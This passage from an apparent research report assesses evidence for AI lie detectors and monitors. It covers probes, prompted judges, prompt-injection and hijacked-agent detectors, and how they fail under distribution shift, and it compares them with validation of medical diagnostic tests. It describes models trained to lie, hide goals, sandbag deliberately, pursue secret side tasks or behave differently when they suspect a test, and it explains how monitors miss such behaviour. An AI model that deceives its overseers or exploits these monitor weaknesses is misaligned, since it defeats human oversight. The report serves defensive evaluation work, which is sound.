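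Weak evidence of belief can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a model organism has only learned a reflex, a lie detector that correctly finds no lie is counted as missing one. A low score on the older model organisms could therefore mean either that the detector missed lies or that there were none to find. Cooney and colleagues warn that even in their own tests, a perfect detector might not reach 100%, because some labels may still be wrong.

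Researchers could verify a model's beliefs in more ways, such as reading them from the model's activations or training the model on documents that plant a known belief. Planting a belief sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so researchers still have to check that it worked. Lies that several methods can reveal may also be easier for any further method to catch, though nobody yet knows how much easier.

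### Grounds for hope

Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. They consider ignoring intent and checking only whether a model says something it believes to be false. For a plain fact, it is often enough to ask the model the same question several times in different words and see whether its answers are consistent. Doubts about role-play and changed beliefs remain, though, and a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie in response to these questions.

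Researchers also disagree about which beliefs a statement must contradict to count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the conversation where it lies, whereas Liars' Bench accepts a contradictory belief that the model holds in another setting. The looser rule makes labelling much easier, but it may be unfair to a probe because the activations may contain no sign of a belief that the model isn't using at the time.

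Other researchers look for falsehoods that nobody created for a test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. (Nanda is an author of this paper too.) Qwen3 models often give false answers on these topics but sometimes give correct ones, which suggests that they know the truth. When asked to classify their own answers, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. This result is encouraging because the dishonesty arose in ordinary commercial training. But the researchers checked the answers against facts taken from GPT-4.1-mini, so the labels record whether a statement is false, not whether the model believed it. An occasional correct answer is decent evidence that a model knows something about a topic, but weaker evidence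 that it knew a particular fact it got wrong.

The lie-detection contest *Aletheia's Quest* raised a similar doubt. EleutherAI built a detector that has a small judge model answer the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then asks the judge whether that reply contains false claims. The detector did well in the contest, but EleutherAI questions how far this counts as lie detection. Such a detector may also miss an agent that misleads people by leaving things out, and those cases would be hard to label.

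Some tests need no label for individual statements. Smith and colleagues suggest games in which bluffing helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is probably useful. It might still be relying on features of the game, such as which players have a reason to lie, so Smith and colleagues also recommend testing it on related games.

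At a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI in February 2026, one discussion group proposed and ranked tests of lie detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), the group's favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it. The group rated transcripts of models that had simply been told to lie as too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. The contest's organisers can see whether the model completed the task and whether the other team caught it, without having to determine what the model believed. A good result would support using the detector to catch that kind of behaviour but would not justify a confident claim about a model's beliefs.

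## How detectors perform outside their own test data

Correct labels make a score accurate for the test cases, but a detector in use will encounter other cases. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and its effect on a detector depends on what has changed. A detector trained on lies about facts may be used on a model that lies about its abilities. The same kinds of case may appear in a new context, for example when a harmful request arrives inside a huge codebase or an agent gets new tools. Positive cases may be much rarer than in the test, which lowers precision even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The company may replace the monitored model with a newer one. The monitored model may also react to being monitored, because it suspects a test or because its training has penalised whatever the detector is designed to detect.

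Published tests cover few of these changes. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Six included no test on a second benchmark or data source, and none varied the share of attacks in its test data.

### New kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings designed to elicit lies. In some settings the model contradicted a fact it had stated correctly without pressure. In others it denied an ability, agreed with a user's mistake or invented a reason for its answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

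Neither longer training nor combining more of the datasets closed the gap. Detectors transferred mainly to lies similar to those they were trained on. For example, one trained on models that denied a skill with ASCII text also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The labels may cause some of this failure. A detector that learns to spot agreement with the user will score well on datasets that label agreement as lying, which would explain the 0.95, but may do poorly on others, which would explain the drop.

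Much larger models did better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about the transcripts. These scores probably overstate its performance, because GPT-5 had assigned the labels and two large language models may make some of the same mistakes. In some settings, the system prompt also told the model being judged to lie, so a judge that saw the prompt could detect the lie from that instruction alone.

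Cooney and colleagues tested a different change, from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training has instilled. For the prompted lies, they had 31 open models answer trivia questions, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. For the trained lies, they made 13 model organisms that hid a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and denied it when asked. They compared a judge that read the model's reasoning with three other detectors:

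- the probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reads activations while the model makes its statement
- a new probe that asks the model "did you lie?" and reads its activations as it answers
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer

The medians for these three, with the prompted figures taken from the models on which the organisms were built, were:

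| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues trained these detectors separately on each model, including each model organism, so the drops in performance can't come from using a probe on a model it wasn't trained on. The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.75 each. The new probe's higher balanced accuracy therefore probably comes more from a better-placed threshold than from a better signal. On the unrelated questions, the ranking itself largely failed.

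A further experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps explain these drops in performance. They used a system prompt to tell the ordinary model to behave like the organisms that hide their beliefs about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions did little better than chance even on these prompted lies, so the unfamiliar behaviour alone was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned organisms. Cooney and colleagues ran this check on only one kind of organism.

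The judge that read the written reasoning performed best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the transcripts in a way that favoured it.

### Probes that did carry over

The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS*, for which researchers at FAR.AI trained probes on a much larger collection of falsehoods. Most training examples were simple, artificial chats in which the model contradicts something earlier in the transcript. In the very different test setting, agents worked through long tasks with many tool calls, and in some runs they had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had strayed from its task, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

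The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, the two sets of agent tasks. The best language model that read the agent's actions had 0.977 and 0.976. Despite these small differences, at a 1% false positive rate the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps taken by Qwen3.5-397B, one of the biggest agents, than a monitor built from Kimi K3, a leading open model, did.

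This is good evidence that a probe can work on tasks unlike its training data. It is weaker evidence that probes beat the best available judges, because the judges couldn't see the agents' reasoning. Providers also blocked many requests to the commercial judges, which made them do worse than the best open ones. The researchers set each threshold using the test steps themselves, which a company can't do in advance. On BashArena, they also asked a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", because vaguer wording caused false alarms in its long runs, but a company may not know what to ask about.

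The same probes did worse on hidden goals. The researchers tested them on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had made and on one new organism of their own. In the main version of this test, the median AUROC was 0.91, but the median recall was only 40% at a 2% false positive rate. Recall ranged from 5% for a model that hid its deliberate mistakes in maths to 94% for the new organism. The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. This did about as well, with a median recall of 39%.

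The probe's results depended heavily on the context of the question. When the transcript first showed the maths model getting a problem wrong on purpose, the probe's AUROC on its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The eighth organism promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt described as enterprise customers. It had no such goal for free users, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The probe was arguably right in both cases, but an auditor with a free account would not have found the goal.

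It isn't clear why the FAR.AI probes carried over when the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned did not. One possible reason is the variety of the FAR.AI training data, which has 28 families of scenario, but two findings don't support this. Performance on agents kept rising as the researchers increased the training set from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, but they drew every sample evenly from all 28 families, so the rise shows only that more examples help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It could also matter that the FAR.AI probes use far more of the activations, in larger models, or that the test was easier. An agent that has just read an instruction to sabotage a task may be easier to catch than one that has learned to sabotage tasks.

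### Longer inputs

Length causes trouble even when the harmful request is of a familiar kind. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts of ordinary length. They then tested them on prompts that also contained whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. Some of the results were:

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
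|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest token scores in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because of simple arithmetic. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 250-token prompt with 200 harmful tokens averages

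$$\frac{200 \times 5 - 50 \times 1}{250} = 3.8$$

and the probe flags it easily. Put the same 200 tokens into a prompt of 900,000, and the average is almost exactly −1. The request hasn't changed, but the code has drowned it out.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem and creates another. If each token has a chance $p$ of scoring above the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens sets off the probe with probability

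$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the false positive rate is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The real probe in the third row flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues averaged within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest-scoring window, so that one stray token would have less effect but a short harmful passage would still stand out. The new probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, although it had never trained on any. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

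The fix addressed only prompt length. The same probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. Prompted judges could also miss more attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the attacks in long prompts, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%, compared with 11% in short ones.

Google later used probes informed by this work in the public versions of Gemini. The team's tests had included many of the changes it expected, such as training on harmless traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. That makes the published rates a better guide than most, but they still come from test sets and don't measure how many attacks the live probes miss.

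### New tools and new benchmarks

An agent's surroundings also include its tools, which companies change often. Abbasi and colleagues built several simple detectors of hijacked agents and trained them on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent transcripts with 103 tools. The crudest looked only at general behaviour, such as how many calls the agent made. Another also counted how often the agent used each tool, and the most sophisticated read the sequence of tools in order. To imitate new tools, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names at test time:

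| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False positive rate, all familiar | False positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely as the share of familiar tools fell. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48%, so a company that replaced half of its agent's tools could already be using the wrong detector. False alarms would also have overwhelmed reviewers, because the sequence detector, with its threshold unchanged, flagged nearly three-quarters of harmless transcripts.

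The sequence detector did poorly on unfamiliar tools because it represents them with a special "unknown" input that never appeared in its training transcripts. Abbasi and colleagues retrained it with a fifth of the tool names replaced by "unknown". It then did just as well on familiar tools as before, kept its false positive rate between 5% and 7% throughout, and had an AUROC of 0.794 when none of the tools were familiar. This small change greatly improved the detector, though it still scored below the crudest one. New tasks did not detectably reduce performance as long as the tools stayed the same.

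Performance fell much further when detectors were tested on another benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran the detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another collection of agent tasks and attacks. Every detector had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task itself was learnable.

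The most accurate detector on AgentDrift only counted words. Its AUROC was 0.999 there but 0.520 on AgentDojo. The program that generated AgentDrift had used different templates for harmless and attacked sessions, so word counts were enough to distinguish them. For example, the string "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training transcripts and 5% of the attacked ones. A near-perfect score on a synthetic benchmark can therefore be a sign of a flaw in the benchmark, especially if a word counter also gets such a score.

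A prompted judge did much better. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. It was not trained on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93, though this may overstate its performance a little because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, its false positive rate rose from 4% on AgentDojo to 31% on AgentDrift, partly because AgentDrift includes harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.32 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

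Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors they had built or adapted, so their results don't show that any particular published detector would fail in the same way. The two benchmarks also differ in many ways, including their tools, attacks and definitions of hijacking, and the study doesn't show which differences mattered most.

### Rarer attacks and unfamiliar harmless traffic

A change in the base rate is the easiest shift to correct for if nothing else changes, because anyone can recalculate precision from the same recall and false positive rate. When the share of sessions that are attacks falls from 2% to 0.1%, the precision of the detector that combines behaviour with tool counts falls from 0.076 to 0.004, or about one real attack in every 250 alerts.

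The calculation fails if the harmless cases are different too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors of prompt injection on a large mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. The best one, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on test data of the same kind and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. It flagged 31% of another 872 harmless prompts, which were taken from public collections and chosen because they touched on subjects such as security or system prompts.

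A different threshold wouldn't have solved this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detector designs, training each design five times. None could keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. In the DeBERTa run they examined closely, the detector classed nearly a third of a wider set of 1,472 harmless look-alikes as attacks, with scores above 0.9. Vocabulary seems to explain some of these errors, because a simple keyword matcher flagged 23% of the look-alikes even though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test.

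Shire and Kim tried an obvious remedy for false alarms, which was to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms almost disappeared on the 600 look-alikes that they had written themselves, but the rate stayed well above 10% on prompts from public collections. Someone who had tested only on the written examples would have thought the problem solved.

They warn that these are stress tests and don't estimate the false positive rate in deployment. That rate depends on how much security-related text a service receives. As a rough illustration, suppose that DeBERTa flags 31% of security-related harmless prompts and 1.2% of all others, catches 99% of attacks, and that 1% of all prompts are attacks:

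| Security-related share of harmless prompts | Overall false positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 12% |

With the same detector and the same share of attacks, a recipe website might see results like those in the first row, while a company that sells security software might see results like those in the last. A service could tell which row applies from a few hundred harmless prompts in its own traffic, which are much easier to collect than attacks.

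### Newer models

A developer that replaces its model has to rebuild any probe on it, because the new model has different activations. It is not known whether the rebuilt probe will work as well. Earlier researchers had found that the Goldowsky-Dill probe design did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the possibility that lies become harder to detect as models improve.

Prompted lies seem to be easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues compared each detector's balanced accuracy on their 31 models with the models' scores on a general capability index. The rank correlation was positive for all four detectors, between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that a more capable model was always easier to catch. They suggest that more capable models may represent their own dishonesty more clearly. Researchers at FAR.AI saw a similar trend in agents, where every probe did far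 worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones.

The trend gives only limited reassurance. Cooney and colleagues measured it only on lies that a prompt had requested. Their organisms were all built on two closely related models of the same size, so nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained lies. They also didn't ask the models to hide anything in their reasoning, and more capable models may be better at hiding things there. Detectors also don't all benefit equally. FAR.AI's four probe designs had similar AUROCs on most of the larger agents, but on Kimi K3 the simplest had 0.89 and the two most complex had 0.98. A developer that had chosen the simplest design based on another model would have chosen poorly for Kimi K3.

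### Models that react to being watched

All the results so far depend on the assumption that the monitored model behaves in much the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Cooney and colleagues list awareness of being evaluated as a challenge for any argument about what a model believes. Models can also find test prompts unrealistic, as Smith and colleagues saw when they asked about role-play scenarios.

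Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. If the suspicion makes it misbehave less, a low number of flags is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The detector's own score could also be too high or too low. It could be too high if a probe partly responds to the thought "this is a test", which might be common among the lies in a benchmark and rare among lies to real users. A model that treats the test as a game might also lie without the internal signs that accompany a serious lie, which would make the score too low. More test cases of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because the model could suspect those too.

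People who try to evade a detector are another problem, and Kramár and colleagues say their improvements do little to stop attackers who adapt.

Training can unintentionally change the reasoning available to a monitor. *Telling FIBS* mentions numerous incidents in which the training of leading models accidentally put pressure on their written reasoning. In an invented example, a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning, and a monitor catches all 80. The developer then accidentally penalises such mentions, and the model still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 30.

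The model takes as many shortcuts as before, but the monitor now raises 30 flags instead of 80 because its recall has fallen from 80% to 30%. The drop in flags looks like a large improvement, and the developer could discover otherwise only by identifying shortcuts some other way, such as by checking the model's actions.

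## How medicine checks published accuracy claims

Doctors relied on published accuracy figures long before AI developers did, and the figures often misled them. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, examined why many diagnostic tests that first seemed promising had proved worthless. They found that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people and had let the test result and the true diagnosis influence each other. Later researchers measured how much such faults inflate reported accuracy.

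### Clear cases and healthy controls

Spectrum bias arises when the people in a study are easier to tell apart than the people a doctor will test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried in an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, so almost any test would do well. The same test would do worse among women in the first days of pregnancy.

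A blood test for a weakened heart shows the same effect with real patients. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett and Haynes, 2002) describes two studies of the test. One team compared patients with healthy people and found that the two groups' results didn't overlap. Another team tried the test on 126 people whom family doctors suspected of having heart failure. It performed much less well, and the team concluded that routine use would probably not improve diagnosis. Conditions that healthy volunteers don't have, such as kidney failure, can also raise the level of the substance the test measures.

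Correcting a test's precision for the base rate isn't enough if its recall and false positive rate also change between groups of patients. In an invented example by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 3% in a study of clear cases and unrelated controls, but 72% and 8% in the general population. If 10% of patients have an infection, the study's rates imply a precision of 78%, while the general population's rates imply 50%.

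The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They took 218 evaluations of medical tests and compared well-designed and badly designed evaluations of the same test. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{diagnostic odds ratio} = \frac{r/(1-r)}{f/(1-f)}$$

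A useless test has a ratio of 1, and a better test has a higher one. Several faults inflated it, and each has a plausible counterpart in detector research:

| Fault in the study | Inflation of the odds ratio (95% interval) | How it could happen with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people and a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | Blatant attacks compared with ordinary chat |
| Different checks for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | Reviewers study flagged transcripts and skim the rest |
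| No criteria given for the test | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | The paper doesn't state the threshold |
| No description of the people studied | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | The paper doesn't say where the harmless cases came from |
| Diagnosis made with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | Labellers can see the detector's score |

If a detector has a reported recall of 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, dividing its odds ratio by three lowers recall to 89% at the same false positive rate. If recall stays at 96% instead, the false positive rate rises to 2.9%. With one true case in 1,000, that rise reduces precision from 8.8% to 3.2%.

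The factor of three is uncertain. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 different studies, using a statistical model that allowed the effect to vary from test to test. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 4.9, but there were only five such studies, and the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was severe for a blood test for infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Other studies that recruited cases and controls separately showed almost no inflation (a factor of 1.1). There is good evidence that comparing extreme groups inflates measured accuracy, but the factor of three is an average over medical tests and can't be assumed to hold for detectors.

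### Detector tests with the same design

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the headline recall of their lie-detecting probe in much this way, by comparing elaborate deceptions with ordinary chat. Tests of prompted lies have a milder version of the problem, because researchers tell the model to lie in one group of transcripts and to be honest in the other, which leaves out most borderline statements.

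The choice of controls can greatly affect a detector's results, as Shire and Kim found when they gave prompt-injection detectors harmless prompts about security. Some evaluations do include harmless prompts of this kind, such as Google's tests of its misuse probes.

The ideal medical study takes a single series of consecutive patients and gives each one both the test and the best available diagnosis, according to *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*. For a monitor, this would mean taking consecutive live transcripts and checking the unflagged ones as carefully as the flagged ones. True cases are rare, so a company would have to read a great many harmless transcripts to find the cases the monitor missed. If it reads only the flagged transcripts, it can measure precision but not recall.

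Spectrum effects also complicate systems that pass suspicious cases from one detector to another. Sackett and Haynes describe data on over 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen had a false positive rate of 11% among patients seen by family doctors, but 84% on surgical wards. Doctors had sent patients to hospital partly because they had that tenderness, so it no longer helped distinguish patients with appendicitis from those without it. Similarly, a prompted judge that reacts to the same words as the probe before it could add little, even if it scores well on unfiltered traffic.

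Medicine has rules for avoiding bias in studies of tests, but many researchers don't follow them. QUADAS-2 is the standard tool for judging bias in the choice of patients, the test, the diagnosis and the timing. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* reports that only 39% of 308 rated studies of tests for blood clots had a low risk of bias in all four areas.

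### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health software company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

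*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Its recall was therefore 33%, at a false positive rate of about 17%.

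Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded any score the model produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. But hospitals buy such a model to find patients whose sepsis doctors haven't noticed, and Epic's definition couldn't test whether the model did this. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive accuracy may have come from the doctors' own judgment, which is close to leakage.

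A single outside test can also be unrepresentative. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC in outside tests of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic itself reported.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient visits, using scores the model had produced in live use. They compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of cases:

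| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time the study confirmed the company's figures (0.83 to 0.86), and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could have got far more alerts or far more missed cases than it expected. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

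Practice was slow to change despite better evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### COVID-19 scans

A whole literature can fail in a similar way to the single sepsis model. In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that would diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of that year. They removed irrelevant and poorly documented papers, and judged that none of the models in the remaining 61 was of potential clinical use.

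This was hard to tell from the published scores. Among the X-ray models, the most successful types of network had accuracies of 0.88 to 0.99. But 54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One paper claimed to test its model on outside data, but that collection included its training images. Some papers used children as the healthy controls, so a model could have scored well by telling children from adults.

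Roberts and colleagues judged the papers' methods and didn't re-run the models, so a few of the models may have been better than their documentation. Other work suggests that the suspicion was justified. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built like those in these studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, meaning features that separate the two groups of images but aren't signs of the disease. Some shortcuts also worked on outside data, so passing an outside test doesn't prove that a model detects the disease. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2021) cite a related example in *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging*. X-rays of collapsed lungs sometimes show the drain that doctors insert to treat them, which a model can use as a shortcut.

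### A randomised trial of mammography

AI-supported breast screening has passed a much harder test. In Sweden, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or a control group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the mammogram. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with the AI, not the AI alone.

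| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The result therefore supports the claim that screening with AI support is not much worse on this outcome than screening without it, but doesn't establish that it is better.

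The difference in recall was significant (p = 0.031) but is easy to overinterpret. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The figures in the table imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer surfaced later. Even a 35% cut in interval cancers would have meant only 0.6 fewer per 1,000 women. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. A monitor's recall could rise for a similar reason if it started to catch many trivial violations that nobody would otherwise have counted.

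### The ladder of evidence

These cases suggest four levels of evidence, each of which can expose problems that the one before it misses:

| Level | What it adds | Medical example | Counterpart for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | Evidence that there is a signal to detect | Epic's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | A published benchmark score |
| Outside test | Other people's cases and definitions | Michigan's 0.63 | Another team tests the detector on its own transcripts |
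| Prospective study | New cases as they arrive | The second sepsis model at four health systems | The detector runs on live traffic and reviewers check a random sample of what it passes |
| Randomised trial | Evidence that using the detector improves results | Swedish breast screening | A company assigns users at random to the new monitor or the old one and compares the harm done |

A system can need adjusting when it moves from old records to new patients, even after a large and careful study. Google's mammography system had higher recall than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites ran the system on new cases, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting.

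Most of the detector results in earlier sections come from the first two levels. OpenAI monitored internal coding sessions in live use, but this isn't a full prospective study because a count of alerts doesn't give recall. A randomised trial would be practical only for fairly common harms. The Swedish trial had about 175 interval cancers, too few to tell a 12% reduction from chance. A company with millions of users could run such a trial on everyday fraud, but not on attempts to build a bioweapon.

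### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Attackers change their methods to get past a monitor, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Even a perfectly run trial of a monitor could therefore stop being a good guide to its accuracy once the people or models it watches learn about it. Medicine has a weak version of this problem, because doctors react to detection software even though diseases don't. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define a case, which would have made the model look more accurate. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which is some reassurance.

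Doctors can also usually confirm who was ill. A biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, and many missed cancers are found within two years, so the Swedish researchers could count them. Some detectors can be checked in a similar way, because people tend to discover a stolen file or a fraudulent payment, but a hidden goal may never be discovered. Sepsis is harder to check than cancer for a similar reason. The four-site study counted only patients who had received cultures and antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated, much as tests of lie detectors leave out lies that no method can find.

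The hardest difference to overcome is how long trials take. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. A trial on the same timetable that began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would report in the middle of 2031. Medical software changes too, but researchers can test a new version on stored mammograms whose outcomes they already know, because breast anatomy stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this for the system used in the Swedish trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers (about 45% for both). Stored transcripts are less useful when a company replaces the model being monitored, because the new model may misbehave in ways the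 old one never did.

AI companies have one advantage over hospitals in checking accuracy claims. The four health systems couldn't run both sepsis models silently side by side, because patients' care depended on the alerts. An AI company can run a new monitor silently on live traffic while still relying on the old one, and can stage attacks to measure how many the new monitor catches. These tests take days or weeks instead of years, so a company could repeat them for every new model.

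## How AI companies and regulators use detector evidence now

An AI company usually builds, tests and runs its own monitors, and decides what to do about the results. Outsiders see only what it publishes, whereas a hospital that buys sepsis software can test it on its own patients. AI safety laws leave most of the checking to the companies.

### Anthropic's argument from missing evidence

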